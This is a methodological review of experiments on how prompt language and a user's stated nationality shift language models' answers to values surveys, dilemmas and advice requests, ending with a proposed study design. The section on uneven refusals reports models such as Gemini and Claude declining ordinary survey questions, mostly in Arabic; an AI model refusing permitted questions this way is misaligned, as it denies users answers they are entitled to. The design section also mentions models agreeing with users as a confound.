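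On ordered questions, the best single answer is always the median respondent's, which is often near the middle of the scale. A model could therefore improve its alignment by moving its answers toward the middle, without using any information about the country. Comparing its answers about Egypt with those of respondents in both Egypt and Argentina would help to detect this.

### Large shifts and small gains

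Shift increased in the same order for all four models:

| Shift | Language only | User statement | Persona | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.137 | 0.166 | 0.193 | 0.261 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.105 | 0.150 | 0.192 | 0.209 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.128 | 0.168 | 0.216 | 0.238 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.128 | 0.169 | 0.216 | 0.255 |

Directional alignment was much smaller and sometimes negative:

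| Directional alignment | Language only | User statement | Persona | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

An answer can move closer to respondents' answers by at most the distance it shifts, so shift is an upper limit on alignment. GPT-5.4's forecasts reached 28% of that limit and Claude's reached 9%. Claude's answers shifted more when it was asked for a forecast than when the user stated their own culture, but the extra shift brought them no closer to respondents' answers. When only the prompt language changed, three of the four models moved slightly away from respondents' answers.

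Random variation makes this contrast look larger. The 21,008 responses amount to one per question for each model, prompt and language-country pair. Models often answer differently when asked the same question again, and every such change adds to the shift, whatever its direction. But in the alignment score, changes towards and away from respondents' answers can cancel out. Repeating the plain English questions would show how much answers shift when the prompt stays the same.

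The user statement produced little alignment, but that isn't a failure, because a model asked by an Egyptian for its view of religion doesn't have to give the view of most Egyptians. Wedgwood and colleagues take no position on how much a model should adapt in this case. The shift of 0.150 to 0.169 shows the models did change some answers, as they did after the same sentence in Jeripity Venkata's dilemmas.

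### Countries that share a language

The 13 language-country pairs cover seven languages:

| Language | Countries |
|---|---|
| Spanish | Mexico, Colombia, Argentina |
| English | United States, Kenya, Great Britain |
| Arabic | Morocco, Jordan, Egypt |
| Chinese | China |
| Russian | Russia |
| Hindi | India |
| French | Canada |

The researchers used three countries each for Arabic, English and Spanish, so they could compare countries within a language. But they named each country in only one language, so language and country are not fully crossed. For example, they asked the question without a country in both English and Arabic, but named Egypt only in Arabic.

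The shift after "I am from X" is always measured from the English answer, so for countries outside the English group it also includes the effect of the language. The statement's own effect is the distance between the two answers in the country's language, with and without the statement. Subtracting the language-only shift from the total shift doesn't isolate this effect. If Arabic moves an answer up one step and the statement moves it back down, the total shift is zero although both cues had an effect.

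The language-only averages probably also understate the effect of switching languages. For the three English-speaking countries, the language-only prompt is the same as the starting point, so its shift should be zero. If the average weights all 13 pairs equally, the average shift for the other ten was 1.3 times as large, between 0.137 and 0.178. This is close to the overall averages for the user statement, though those may also be higher for the ten pairs. The shifts from the persona and forecast instructions are more clearly larger than those from language alone.

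The comparison group changes too. The researchers compared a language-only answer in Arabic with the answers of everyone the WVS interviewed in Arabic. For an answer about Egypt, they used only people interviewed in Arabic in Egypt. They therefore compared the Canadian answers with those of people interviewed in French, even though the prompt named only Canada.

The language of a question may also matter more when the question is about an unknown respondent. Asseri and Asseri prompted JEV, the model that returns only probabilities, without describing a person. They used eight request designs, each in English and Arabic, and in 15 of the 16 combinations the answers were closer to those of JEV's American personas than its Saudi ones. The exception was an Arabic request to predict which answer a survey respondent would choose, which gave a result about midway between the two. JEV may have used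 Arabic there as a clue to the respondent's nationality, but one exception in one unusual model is weak evidence.

### Where forecasts came closest

Forecasts had higher alignment than persona answers in all 13 pairs for GPT-5.4 and Gemini, in 11 for Qwen, and in seven for Claude, which is about what chance would produce. Jordan had the highest alignment for every model except Claude, and alignment was also high for Egypt, India, China, Kenya and Colombia. The Kenyan prompts were in English, so high alignment didn't depend on switching from English to another language.

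Every model had difficulty with Great Britain, Canada and the United States. GPT-5.4's forecasts gained 0.010, 0.018 and 0.025 respectively, and Qwen's moved away from respondents in all three countries. Wedgwood and colleagues think the models handle large, well-known differences better than the small adjustments these countries require.

Results by topic followed a similar pattern. GPT-5.4's forecasts gained 0.187 on religion and science, compared with an average gain of 0.073. On trust in institutions, the same model greatly overestimated how far India's trust is above the world average and failed to predict China's unusually high trust. It also predicted slightly above-average optimism about science in Argentina and Colombia, where respondents were less optimistic than average.

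Eriksson and colleagues found the same unevenness when they asked four models to forecast ratings of everyday behaviour. For each scenario, they correlated the forecasts with survey ratings across 90 societies. The average correlation was only 0.23 to 0.33, depending on the model. Forecasts were much better for kissing and flirting than for talking or reading a newspaper. Perhaps writers discuss national differences over kissing more openly, and the same could be true of religion. If so, asking a model for a forecast tests what it has read about a country as much as how well it can reason about the people there.

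When the same researchers named no society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own forecasts for the United States, and the fourth model's ratings were second closest to its US forecast. But the ratings weren't especially close to the norms Americans themselves reported in the survey, which ranked between 4th and 24th closest among the 90 societies. An English prompt that names no country may therefore bring out a model's picture of Americans, which can differ from Americans' own views.

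Wedgwood and colleagues also tested three models built for one language: Jais-2-8B-Chat in Arabic, YandexGPT-5-Lite-8B in Russian and Airavata in Hindi. None did as well as the forecasts of GPT-5.4 or Gemini for the same countries. Jais reversed the usual order, with average alignment of 0.011 for the user statement, 0.004 for the persona and −0.022 for the forecast. The advantage of forecasting therefore doesn't hold for every model, and it may depend on a model's size as well as its training.

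### Uneven refusals

The alignment scores leave out questions that a model refused or answered too vaguely to score. The share of usable answers differed greatly:

| Model | Usable answers, lowest to highest of the four prompts |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.7% to 99.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 96.3% to 99.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% to 92.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.0% to 86.1% |

Claude's refusals were mostly in Arabic. Gemini often refused when the prompt named a country, mainly in Arabic and less often in Russian and Hindi. The same question and wording could therefore produce a usable answer in Spanish but none in Arabic.

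Gemini had the highest forecast alignment, 0.075 against GPT-5.4's 0.073, but it gave usable answers to only 79.0% of those prompts. Counting each missing answer as no gain would lower the scores to about 0.059 for Gemini and 0.071 for GPT-5.4. That may understate Gemini's alignment, since Arabic was also where its forecasts did best. Comparing the models only on questions both answered would be fairer.

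### The language of the question and of the answer

When a user switches to Korean, the model normally answers in Korean too, so the languages of the question and the answer change together. Won and Hu separated the two in August 2026. They took 600 requests for advice from an English-language internet forum, 150 each about work, friends, relationships and family, and translated them into twelve languages. They tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5, GPT-4o, three versions of Google's Gemma 4 and two of Qwen3.6.

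They compared four strategies with a plain English baseline:

| Strategy | Question | Persona | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| English baseline | Original English | None | English |
| Translate-then-generate | English, after translation into the other language and back | None | English |
| One-stage English output | Other language | None | English |
| Native-language generation | Other language | None | Other language, with an English translation afterwards |
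| Native-speaker persona | Original English | In English, for example "You are a native Korean speaker" | English |

One request came from someone whose boyfriend always responds to criticism with "I didn't mean to". GPT-5.5's Korean answer suggested telling him that the feedback was meant to improve the relationship and wasn't an attack. When it answered in English as a native Korean speaker, it suggested telling him to take responsibility.

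The researchers measured such differences with two tasks. In one, models chose between confrontation, disengagement and redirection (an indirect route such as a mediator or a compromise). In the other, GPT-4o scored the written advice for eight kinds of practical guidance, including planning and problem-solving. The last column below shows how far the combined score differs from the English baseline, in standard deviations.

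| Strategy | Confrontation | Redirection | Practical guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| English baseline | 34.1% | 52.0% | 0 |
| Translate-then-generate | 35.4% | 50.3% | −0.09 |
| One-stage English output | 30.1% | 54.6% | −0.32 |
| Native-language generation | 28.8% | 57.6% | −0.54 |
| Native-speaker persona | 32.3% | 53.4% | −0.98 |

Translating the question into another language and back changed little, so meaning lost in translation probably doesn't explain the other results. Asking the question in the other language then lowered confrontation by 5.3 percentage points and guidance by 0.23. Having the model also answer in that language lowered them by a further 1.3 percentage points and 0.22, respectively.

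For written advice, the two languages therefore seem to matter about equally. However, the last step also includes a translation into English, which may lose some detail. The choice of action is weaker evidence about the effect of the answer language, because the final instruction and the three options were always in English.

A question in Korean that asks for an answer in English can also suggest a particular user, perhaps a Korean speaker who lives abroad. The same difficulty arises with an American who fills in a survey in Chinese.

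### Whose background the persona changes

The native-speaker persona reduced guidance more than using the other language did. The reduction was similar across language groups, at 0.98 for the East Asian languages, 0.93 for both the Germanic and the Middle Eastern ones, and 1.08 for the Romance ones. If the models were using information about Korean or Dutch speakers, the reductions would probably vary more. It is more likely that any such persona line reduces guidance, perhaps by making the advice shorter. Adding "You are a native English speaker" to the baseline would test this.

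The choice of action did depend on the language:

| Share choosing confrontation | Translate-then-generate | Native-language generation | Native-speaker persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| East Asian languages | 33.0% | 23.0% | 28.0% |
| Middle Eastern languages | 36.1% | 27.5% | 31.5% |
| Romance languages | 35.3% | 30.7% | 33.4% |
| Germanic languages | 37.2% | 34.1% | 37.0% |

Giving the model a persona reproduced the order of the language groups, but its answers favored confrontation more often in each. This makes some sense, since the persona describes the adviser, while the language of the question comes from the user. A sensible adviser might treat an English speaker who asks a Korean friend for advice differently from a Korean who asks in Korean.

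The averages also hide large differences between models:

| Model | Guidance, native language | Guidance, persona | Confrontation, translate-then-generate | Confrontation, native language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.23 | −0.15 | 38.4% | 19.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.46 | −0.51 | 35.2% | 29.4% |
| GPT-4o | −0.34 | −1.30 | 39.1% | 31.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.75 | −1.39 | 48.9% | 46.3% |

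It was mainly GPT-4o and the Gemma and Qwen models that gave less guidance as a persona than in the native language. GPT-5.5 gave about as much in both cases, and Claude gave slightly more as a persona. Yet Claude's choice of action depended most on the language, with confrontation falling by about half. A model's advice can evidently stay detailed while the action it recommends changes.

Won and Hu checked their results using only the 56% of questions that kept almost the same meaning in translation. The difference in confrontation between native-language generation and the persona did not change direction in any of the twelve languages. When Claude Sonnet 5 rescored a sample of the advice, its scores matched GPT-4o's on the direction of seven of the eight guidance differences between those two strategies.

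None of the strategies included a user statement or named a country, and a native Spanish speaker could be from Mexico or Spain. The study also has no prompt that combines a Spanish question with a Spanish-speaking persona. It can separate the language of the question from the language of the answer, but it can't show how either combines with a stated nationality.

### English speakers from five countries

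In a 2025 study, researchers at the Universitat Oberta de Catalunya (UOC) gave GPT-4o a short personality questionnaire in English, Hebrew, Brazilian Portuguese, Slovak, Spanish and Turkish. They also had it answer in English as a native speaker from the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada, Australia or Ireland. According to UOC's *ChatGPT changes its personality and adopts cultural stereotypes*, the scores differed significantly between languages, and the model's answers as the five English speakers matched national stereotypes.

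The researchers attribute the differences between languages partly to cultural associations rather than to translation alone. The English-speaking personas don't settle whether this is right, because they show only that GPT-4o responds to a country's name. To find out whether Spanish has the same effect, experimenters would have to give the questionnaire in Spanish with several stated countries, such as Mexico and Spain. Jacopo Amidei, one of the researchers, warns that the scores aren't exact measures and can't be compared directly with people's. The model's scores were reasonably consistent for extraversion and neuroticism but less so for psychoticism.

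## How to read an interaction between language and culture

The interaction between language and stated culture has varied a great deal in these experiments. It was close to zero in Haslett's surveys and large for India in Venkata's dilemmas, and in some models the language effect changed direction once the prompt named a country. A regression, an equation that predicts each score from the cell it came from, helps to show what such results can mean. For two languages and one country, it is:

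Score = b₀ + b₁ × Language + b₂ × Country + b₃ × Language × Country + error

In the invented scores for the eldest-child dilemma, the model scored 4.2 in English and 3.8 in Hindi when the prompt stated no country. With "I am from India", it scored 3.4 in English and 3.3 in Hindi. The meaning of each coefficient depends on how the categories are coded. Many analysts code English and no country as 0, and Hindi and India as 1. Others use −0.5 and +0.5.

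| Coefficient | Meaning with 0 and 1 | Value | Meaning with −0.5 and +0.5 | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b₀ | Score in English with no country | 4.2 | Average of the four cells | 3.675 |
| b₁ | Language effect with no country | −0.4 | Average language effect | −0.25 |
| b₂ | Stated-culture effect in English | −0.8 | Average stated-culture effect | −0.65 |
| b₃ | Interaction | +0.3 | Interaction | +0.3 |

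Only b₃ is the same under both codings. With codes of −1 and +1, b₃ would be a quarter as large, so a published interaction of 0.075 could describe the same data.

Readers often mistake b₁ in the 0/1 version for an overall effect. A comment under *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) describes a study of hospitals in which leadership had a coefficient of about +1 and its interaction with large size had one of about −1. Leadership therefore mattered only in small hospitals, but the study concluded that it mattered in general. With Venkata's averages, b₁ would be −0.29 under one coding and −0.13 under the other. If a model had a stable stance, b₁, b₂ and b₃ would be small, and b₀ would show where its answers centre.

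### Four patterns

The next table keeps three of the invented scores and changes only the Hindi prompt that states India.

| Pattern | Hindi, India stated | Language effect, no country | Language effect, India stated | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 3.0 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Sub-additive | 3.3 | −0.4 | −0.1 | +0.3 |
| Effect in one condition only | 3.4 | −0.4 | 0 | +0.4 |
| Reversal | 3.7 | −0.4 | +0.3 | +0.7 |

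In the additive pattern, prompting in Hindi has its full effect even after the user has named India. A guess by the model about the user's nationality can't explain that, so the pattern favours linguistic association, with the stated country as a separate influence. But both Hindi cells would also shift equally if the translation worded every dilemma a little more strongly, or if the judge read polite Hindi as deference to the family.

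A sub-additive pattern suggests redundant cues, since Hindi already conveys most of the information in "I am from India". The pattern could also come from a scale limit, as in the religion ratings for Egypt. A stated country that moves the score in the opposite direction can separate these explanations. Suppose "I am from Germany" raises the English score to 4.4. If Hindi had little effect with India only because the score was near the floor, it should have its full effect with Germany. If Hindi works as a hint about nationality, it should have little effect with Germany too, since the user has said they are from there.

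When language matters only if the prompt names no country, redundancy is again the obvious explanation, but the country label may also override everything else in the prompt. An instruction to answer as "an average person from China" could produce a stereotype that ignores other details, including facts unrelated to nationality. Adding such facts is an easy way to test this. If a user's age or income changes the advice only when no country is stated, the label is suppressing information in general, and the missing language effect is weak evidence about the effect of language.

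Some claims of an interaction rest on a statistical mistake. The research-methods blog Data Colada points out that people often infer an interaction because one effect is significant and the other isn't. But an effect of −0.30 with p = 0.04 and one of −0.25 with p = 0.08 are practically the same. To claim an interaction, the analyst has to test the difference between the two effects.

None of the three explanations predicts a reversal on its own. Naming India in English may bring out stereotypes, as stating a Chinese identity in English seemed to do. But a combination of more ordinary causes would give the same numbers. Suppose Hindi lowers the score by 0.7 because the model guesses the user's country, and raises it by 0.3 because of a quirk of translation. When no country is stated, the total effect is −0.4. When the country is stated, the guess no longer matters and only the +0.3 from translation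 remains.

### Interactions that depend on the scale

An interaction can also appear or disappear when the units of measurement change. Suppose the outcome is the share of answers, p, that advise the eldest child to stay with the parents. Statisticians often analyse such shares as log-odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), and call one unit a logit. In the next example, Hindi always adds one logit and the statement about India always adds two.

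| | No country stated | India stated | Stated-culture effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, log-odds | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Hindi, log-odds | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Language effect, log-odds | 1 | 1 | |
| English, share | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.38 |
| Hindi, share | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.22 |
| Language effect, share | 0.23 | 0.07 | |

The interaction is exactly zero in log-odds, but in shares it is 0.07 − 0.23 = −0.16. The negative value looks like a clear case of redundant cues, although Hindi had the same effect on the log-odds in both columns. The interaction can even have opposite signs on the two scales. If the last cell had log-odds of 3.5, the interaction would be +0.5 in log-odds and still −0.14 in shares. Uri Simonsohn warns about this problem on Data Colada.

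Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, explained which interactions remain when the measurement scale changes. In the memory experiments he discussed, researchers measure the probability of a correct answer to learn about the information behind it. They can usually assume only that the relation is monotonic, meaning that more information never lowers the probability. Under that assumption, only a crossover interaction has a clear interpretation. In a crossover, the order of one factor's levels depends on the other factor, as when prompting in Hindi lowers the score if no country is stated but raises it if one is.

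Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, call the remaining interactions removable because some monotonic change of scale would make them vanish. In their example of a 100 km drive, the same 10 km/h increase saves 30 minutes when starting from 40 km/h but about 14 minutes when starting from 60 km/h. They regard floor and ceiling effects as only one form of this problem, so keeping scores away from the ends of the scale doesn't solve it. Rohrer and Arslan, in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, extend the warning to yes-or-no outcomes and bounded rating scales, and nearly all the experiments on language models use one or the other.

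An interaction is removable if half of it is smaller than both the average language effect and the average stated-culture effect, ignoring signs. Otherwise, it is a crossover. In the invented scores, half the interaction is 0.15, smaller than the average effects of language (0.25) and culture (0.65), so the interaction is removable. In Venkata's averages, half the interaction is 0.16, larger than the average language effect (0.13) though smaller than the culture effect (0.36). This counts as a crossover, but only because the language effect with a stated country is +0.03, barely above zero. GPT-5's individualism scores show a much clearer crossover, with a language effect of −3.50 when no identity is stated and +54.25 when the stated identity is Chinese.

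Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer (2014) go further in *Buy three but get only two*, arguing that the smallest of the three effects is always ambiguous. In Venkata's averages, that would be the average language effect.

The choice of scale is less of a problem when the measured outcome is what people care about. If we want to know how many users a chatbot tells to stay at home, shares are the right unit and the −0.16 is real. But nobody knows the right unit for testing whether the model treats Hindi and "I am from India" as the same clue, so an analyst should report that result on both scales. *The monotonic linear model* (2024) offers a statistical test for removable interactions.

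### How much data an interaction needs

Suppose a study spreads N answers equally over four cells, and scores within each cell have a standard deviation of σ. The average language effect compares the mean of one half of the answers with the mean of the other half, so its standard error is 2σ/√N. The interaction is calculated by adding and subtracting the four cell means, each based on only a quarter of the answers, so its standard error is 4σ/√N. Because standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, detecting an interaction as large as the average language effect takes four times as many answers.

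An interaction half as large as the average effect takes sixteen times as much data to detect with the same power (*You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, 2018). A study with an 80% chance of detecting the average effect would have only a 10% chance of detecting that interaction. Estimates of the interaction that did reach significance would on average be more than three times too large.

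An interaction half the size of the main effect is a reasonable guess for a drug that works slightly better in one group of patients, but redundant cues can produce much larger interactions. If naming India completely removes a language effect of −0.4, the average language effect is −0.2 and the interaction is 0.4. The interaction is then twice as large as the average effect, so detecting either one takes the same sample size.

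Testing whether stated culture changes the difference between Hindi and English prompts takes many more answers than measuring that difference alone. Data Colada calculates that if a two-cell study has 80% power, adding two cells of the same size to test whether another factor eliminates the effect gives only 51% power for that test. If the factor removes only 70% of the effect, a two-cell study of 100 would have to become a four-cell study of 800 to keep the same power.

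Unequal cell sizes make the interaction estimate even less precise. Venkata's English baseline had only 30 answers, so his 840 answers would estimate the interaction about as precisely as 360 spread evenly across the cells, even if every answer were independent. The scores from one of his judges had a standard deviation of 0.73, which implies a standard error of about 0.15 for an interaction of 0.32.

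### Dilemmas and countries as samples

A thousand more answers to the same ten dilemmas mostly show how a language model answers those ten, so these numbers are harder to reach than the low cost of generating answers may suggest.

In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark called a version of this mistake the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. Researchers treat a fixed effect as constant across the cases they want to generalise to, while a random effect varies among them. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) retells the thought experiment behind the idea, in which two experimenters draw different random sets of nouns and verbs from the same language. Each may find a reliable difference between their nouns and verbs that doesn't appear in the other's words. Testing more people on the same words would only make each experimenter more certain of their own result.

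Forster and Dickinson's *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* reports simulations in which, in extreme cases, the usual tests produced false positives at least ten times as often as intended. At that rate, a test meant to give false positives 5% of the time would give them at least half the time. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* remarks that most researchers would distrust a comparison of five people with five others, yet many accept comparisons based on equally few stimuli.

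The same arithmetic applies to dilemmas. Let J be the number of dilemmas and R the number of answers to each one in each language. Let τ be the standard deviation of the language effect between dilemmas and σ that of repeated answers to one prompt. The standard error of the average language effect is then:

√(τ²/J + 2σ²/(J × R))

With invented values of τ = 0.5 and σ = 0.3, it works out as follows:

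| Dilemmas | Answers per dilemma in each language | Total answers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 20 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 100 | 2,000 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 1 | 200 | 0.07 |

However many times the model answers, ten dilemmas can't bring the standard error below 0.16.

A mixed model, a regression with both fixed and random effects, can account for variation between dilemmas. Random intercepts let some dilemmas draw more individualist advice than others, but those differences cancel when the same dilemma appears in both languages. The model therefore also needs random slopes, which let the language effect differ between dilemmas. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends adding slopes when a condition varies within items, unless the software can't fit them.

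Venkata fitted mixed models with random intercepts to the gap between the advice and the survey benchmark, but not to the interaction. In those models, dilemmas accounted for 27% of the variance and countries for 19%, though his mistakes in the benchmark affect both figures. A rough substitute for a mixed model of the interaction is to treat countries as the sample. Without Nigeria, where the language never changed, the eight remaining interactions average 0.36, with a standard error of 0.11 and a 95% interval of about 0.11 to 0.61. So the result probably doesn't depend on India alone. This calculation doesn't account for any error in the small English baseline that all eight countries share.

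The claim being tested determines which factors should be random effects. For a claim about India, India is a fixed effect and no other countries need to be sampled, but a claim about stated nationality in general requires random effects for countries, and eight countries is a small sample. Models are usually fixed effects because researchers want to compare those particular models. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) treats models as fixed and questions as random, and reports that its first attempt specified the random effects incorrectly.

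Repeated answers are needed to separate a three-way interaction from noise. *DEPART* (2026), which compares 7 models on about 18 benchmarks in 54 languages, leaves out the interaction between model, benchmark and language because it has only one result per combination. Similarly, an experiment with one answer per combination of dilemma, language and country can't separate the interaction between all three from noise.

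### Showing that language makes no difference

A non-significant language effect is weak evidence for a stable stance, because a small or noisy study often misses a real effect. Venkata calls GPT-5.4 "language-agnostic" based on p = 0.097, and Sun and Wang call several effects negligible because their tests were not significant.

An equivalence test is a better way to check whether a difference is too small to matter. Before collecting data, the researcher sets a margin, which is the largest difference they would consider negligible in either direction. They then use two one-sided tests to check whether the true difference is above the lower limit and below the upper one. At the 5% level, this is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between those limits.

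For GPT-5.4, the difference of +0.094 and its p-value imply a 90% interval of roughly 0.00 to 0.19. The model would pass an equivalence test with a margin of 0.2 points on the five-point scale but fail with a margin of 0.1, so anyone who chooses the margin after seeing the interval can get either result. The interval is also too narrow because it treats all 90 pairs as independent.

Sun and Wang's averages would do well on this test. Their language difference for the causes of behaviour was 0.023 on a seven-point scale, with a 90% interval of about −0.01 to 0.06. Yet the difference for Qwen by itself was 0.567 in that experiment, so a claim of stability needs a separate test for each model, language and stated country it covers. Because the claim requires every test to pass, the researcher doesn't need to correct for multiple tests.

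The margin should come from outside the experiment. It might be the smallest difference that readers notice when they compare two pieces of advice, or the gap between a model's answers to two English paraphrases, though the second option gives an erratic model a wider margin. For an 80% chance of passing when the true difference is zero, the standard error must be about a third of the margin. A margin of 0.2 therefore requires a standard error of about 0.07. The hundred dilemmas in the table above are enough to reach that, but ten are too few.

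Passing shows only that the answers stayed put. A model that always picks the middle of the scale would pass as well.

### Control conditions

Comparing one English wording with one Hindi wording can't separate the effect of language from the effect of wording. Using several paraphrases in each language solves this, provided that the analysis treats wording as another random effect.

Back-translation catches changes in meaning. A second translator, who hasn't seen the original, turns the Hindi text back into English, and the researcher compares the two English versions. Running the back-translated text as an extra English condition, as Won and Hu did, shows whether any changes affect the model's answers. The method can miss differences in tone, because a skilled translator may turn stiff Hindi into natural English.

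The stated country needs a control, such as "I am left-handed" or "I am writing this on a Tuesday", since any extra sentence just before the question might change the answer. The control sentences should appear in every language, because an added sentence may have a different effect in Hindi. The wording of the country label should also vary. Venkata tested only "I am from India" and left open whether a more natural cue, such as a mention of parents in Jaipur, would have the same effect.

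Judges should not know the prompt language or the stated country, so they should see only translations into one language, with place names and other clues to the country, such as rupees, removed. Translation can hide a difference in tone, so native speakers should score a sample of the originals.

Refusals and evasive answers belong in the results. Venkata had none in 840 answers, but in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* Wedgwood and colleagues found that Gemini's share of usable answers depended on the prompt. If a model refuses more often in Arabic, the remaining Arabic answers may concern easier questions. If 20% of the answers in a cell are missing and the others average 3.5 on a five-point scale, the full average could be anywhere from 3.0 to 3.8, a range wider than most of the effects in these studies. Comparing only the questions that the model answered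 in every cell removes this problem but leaves out the most sensitive questions.

### A language effect that survives a stated country

If Hindi and English prompts both say the user is from India and the model's answers still differ, a guess about nationality is no longer a good explanation. The difference could come from the values in Hindi text, but it could also come from differences in the prompts' exact wording or level of formality.

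If wording differences between the language versions of a prompt shift the answers by the same amount for every stated culture, that shift cancels out of the interaction but remains in full in each language effect. An experiment can therefore measure the interaction quite well and still misjudge the effect of the language itself.

Mismatched cells, where the prompt language differs from the language of the user's stated culture, don't show why a language changes the score. If Hindi lowers the score equally for users from India, Germany and Brazil, the cause may be the model's associations with Hindi or a strongly worded translation.

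The researcher would learn more by writing each dilemma in both formal and casual versions of English and Hindi. If formal English shifts the advice as much as formal Hindi does, formality is probably the cause. It probably isn't the cause if casual and formal Hindi both differ from English by the same amount. Writing half the dilemmas in Hindi first and translating them into English would also help, so that the Hindi versions aren't always the translations.

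Even then, register and association aren't fully separate. Formal Hindi may be more common in texts that encourage duty, in which case the model would associate the formality itself with duty. In practice, such an effect would disappear for users who write casually. To trace an effect to training text, researchers have to change that text, as Waight and colleagues did for political questions.

### Specification of a sound experiment

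The following design would test whether Hindi changes a model's advice on personal dilemmas, and whether it does so by suggesting an Indian user.

1. **Fix the claim.** Name the main comparison before collecting data, here the Hindi effect with no country and with India stated. Set an equivalence margin, such as 0.2 on a five-point scale, and publish the plan.

2. **Cross the factors.** Use English, Hindi and German. Combine each with four options: no added sentence, an irrelevant sentence, "I am from India" and "I am from Germany". This gives twelve cells of equal size, including mismatched ones. With two countries, the conclusions apply to India and Germany only.

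3. **Write 100 dilemmas.** In half of them, the user should lean towards the family's wishes, so that a habit of agreeing with users doesn't look like individualism. Give each dilemma three wordings per language, with some variation in register, and check them by back-translation.

4. **Simulate the study.** Generate artificial data with plausible effects, fit the planned model and count how often it finds them. MRC CBU's *Is it really difficult to detect interactions?* demonstrates the procedure. Add dilemmas if the power is too low.

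5. **Collect the answers.** The design has 100 × 3 × 12 = 3,600 prompts for each model. Run each one twice in a fresh conversation and in random order, which makes 7,200 answers. Record the exact model version, the settings and the dates.

6. **Score blind.** Record what each answer recommends separately from how individualist it sounds. Use judges who don't know the cell, and have native speakers check a sample. Count refusals as an outcome of their own.

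7. **Fit one mixed model per language model.** Average the two answers to each prompt first. In the notation of the statistics package lme4, the model is:

   `score ~ language * label + (1 | dilemma) + (1 | dilemma:language) + (1 | dilemma:label) + (1 | dilemma:language:label) + (1 | dilemma:language:wording)`

The part before the brackets contains the effects of language and label and their product. The bracketed terms let the average score and these effects vary between dilemmas, and they also account for differences between wordings.

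8. **Report every cell.** Give all twelve averages along with the effects and their intervals. Repeat the analysis in log-odds for the recommendations, and state whether any interaction crosses over.

9. **Compare the predictions.** If Hindi works as a hint about nationality, its effect should survive the irrelevant sentence and fall inside the margin when the user states either country. If it has an effect of its own, that effect should remain with all four options. For a stable stance, every language and country effect should fall inside the margin.

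10. **Repeat the study on the next model version.** The same prompts and scoring rules make the two versions comparable.
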